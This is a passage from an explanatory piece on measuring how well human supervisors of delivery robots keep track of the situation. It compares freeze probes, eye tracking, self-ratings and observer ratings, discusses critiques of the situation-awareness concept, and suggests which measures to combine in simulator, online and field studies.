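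Self-ratings are more useful alongside probes than in place of them. A supervisor who rates their awareness highly but answers most queries wrongly is unlikely to check the robots again, and identifying such a supervisor requires both measures.

### What gaze adds, and what it can't show

Eye trackers record attention continuously and don't interrupt the task. They can show what three freezes in a run could miss, for example that a supervisor last looked at Robot B 50 seconds before it got stuck, or took 30 seconds to look at it afterwards.

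Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 articles that compared bodily measurements with a direct test or rating of awareness. They found that awareness correlated with eye movements that people control, such as how often and how long they look at something. The evidence on heart activity was mixed. The studies of electrical activity in the brain all had positive results, but there were too few for a firm conclusion.

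*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that only four of the ten studies that used SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation between its scores and at least one eye measure. An eye tracker produces many measures, so some of these correlations may be due to chance. Gaze and heart rate also change with workload, which makes it hard to tell whether they reflect a supervisor's awareness or how busy the supervisor is.

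A study of an underwater robot arm illustrates how ambiguous gaze can be. In *Improving Human-Robot Team Transparency with Eye-tracking based Situation Awareness Assessment* (Aderinto, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2024), 15 people chose how the arm should grasp six objects. Software suggested several grasps for them to choose from, and the arm carried out the chosen one by itself. The researchers measured how far people's gaze jumped from one point to the next, on the theory that larger and more variable jumps mean someone is searching for information and so has less awareness.

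Before people made their choice, the jumps were largest on average for easy objects, such as a can, and smallest for difficult ones, such as a crate. If large jumps indicate low awareness, people were more aware when the task was harder. This may be because everyone got the easy objects first and had more practice by the time they reached the difficult ones. Aderinto and colleagues interpreted variable gaze before the choice as a search for information, and variable gaze afterwards as a sign that people had lost interest while they waited for the arm to move. Both readings are plausible, but the eye data can't confirm either. The study did not include probe questions, and they recommend that future studies check gaze against such questions or system logs. They also say that the connection between gaze and projection remains unclear.

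Gaze data are most informative when combined with the supervisor's answer to a probe. Suppose Robot B stops, and a freeze half a minute later includes a question about what the robot is doing.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at Robot B after it stopped | Probably noticed and understood | Saw it but misread it, or forgot |
| Did not look | Guessed, worked it out, or heard an alarm | Missed it |

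The display may need a clearer symbol if most wrong answers come from people who looked, or an alert if most come from people who didn't. Telling these cases apart takes both the queries and the eye tracker. The experiment with six dials avoided this problem because seeing a pointer cross a line takes no interpretation.

### Is situation awareness a real cause?

Some critics doubt that situation awareness explains anything. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned of circular reasoning. For example, someone might say that a supervisor left a robot in the road because they had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is that they left the robot there. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later argued that such terms relabel an error without explaining it, and that no evidence could disprove explanations that rely on them. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also cites Dekker's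 warning that investigators can use the phrase to blame people after an accident.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this kind of criticism in 2008. They argued that awareness is separate from performance, because researchers can compare what a person believes about a situation with the true state of the world. They also cited many experiments in which the concept had helped predict how people work with automation.

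The reply works when researchers have measured awareness. If a supervisor's answer during a freeze shows that they believe Robot B is moving when it has been stuck for a minute, that is evidence of a false belief whether or not the delivery later fails. The reply doesn't justify an accident report that infers lost awareness from the accident itself.

The criticism that the theory can't be falsified is harder to dismiss. If researchers treat awareness as relevant only to the performance measures it correlates with, they can never find that it has no effect. They can avoid this by stating in advance which queries should predict which actions. For example, they might predict that supervisors who know which robot is stuck will reach it at least ten seconds sooner than those who don't. If those supervisors reach it no sooner, the theory has failed a fair test, at least for that task.

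Other critics accept the concept but think it is a mistake to measure it in one person's head. In their view, awareness belongs to the whole system of people, displays and machines, and depends on whether information gets to whoever needs it. For example, Team CoSTAR's software assistant remembered tasks for the supervisor. A freeze probe about those tasks might show that the supervisor knew less than before, even if the team as a whole kept track of them better.

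This is a strong argument against asking supervisors to recall everything their equipment stores for them, but a weaker one against probes in general, since a supervisor who doesn't know what the assistant is tracking may not realise when it has failed. The systems view is also hard to put into practice. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for measuring a system's awareness, and studies have mostly modelled how knowledge is connected across people and equipment rather than scoring it.

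In *State-of-science*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues divide theories of situation awareness into those about individuals, teams and systems, and discuss matching the theory to the case. At the delivery company, a researcher studying whether one person understands a new map can test that person alone. If customers phone one office to report a stuck robot and the supervisor sits in another, the researcher should also measure how long the report takes to reach the supervisor.

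### Which measures to combine

Different settings allow different combinations.

| Setting | Main evidence of awareness | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Freeze probes on all three levels | Time to deal with planted problems, eye tracking, confidence in each answer |
| Online study | A few short, varied queries with the display hidden | Confidence in each answer, speed and accuracy of actions in the task |
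| Field trial | Routine questions that the supervisor can postpone | Time to deal with real problems, observer ratings, eye tracking where practical |

In a simulator, freeze probes should be the core of the study, because the researcher can safely hide the displays and knows the true state of everything. *Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends at least two or three freezes per run, three to six minutes apart, each with about 10 to 15 queries and a two-minute limit. That limit may be too short for long queries, because 15 queries leave 8 seconds each, and someone who reads two and a half words a second needs all 8 to read 20 words. Ten queries, or shorter ones, would be safer.

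How quickly supervisors deal with planted problems shows whether they act on what they know. If a new display raises probe scores but supervisors rescue stuck robots no sooner, they may lack a quick way to intervene, or the queries may have covered facts that don't matter for a rescue. If rescues get faster but probe scores stay the same, the display may be directing people to the right robot without teaching them anything they can recall later.

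An online study gives the researcher less time and less control than a laboratory study. Two or three queries drawn from a larger set are better than a single query that participants learn to expect. Asking "How sure are you?" after each answer takes a few seconds and helps to separate knowledge from guesses. A long self-rating questionnaire at the end is a poorer use of the time. If participants can act on the robots, the software can record what they do without lengthening the study. Eye tracking is better done in the laboratory, where the researcher can calibrate the equipment and control the light.

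Situation awareness is hardest to measure in field trials. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out that interruptions make SAGAT difficult to use in real traffic. Instead, a dispatcher could ask the supervisor which robots are delayed and why, at times when the answer would be useful anyway. The researcher could then score the replies against the logs and record every question the supervisor put off. The logs also show how long each stranded robot waited for help, though a long wait may mean only that the supervisor was dealing with something more urgent.

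An experienced supervisor can watch people work and rate their situation awareness, preferably without knowing which display is being tested. The evidence for such ratings is limited. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a study of 14 people in an infantry setting in which observer ratings correlated with SAGAT scores. But in healthcare, where most of the research comes from, ratings of awareness were often less reliable than ratings of other skills, perhaps because awareness, unlike communication, can't be observed directly. Having two observers rate each person independently would show how closely their ratings agree.

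The company can also try out its field measures in the simulator first. If observer ratings or response times correlate with freeze scores, they are reasonable substitutes on the street, where the company can't pause traffic to ask questions. If they don't, the company should find out why before relying on them.
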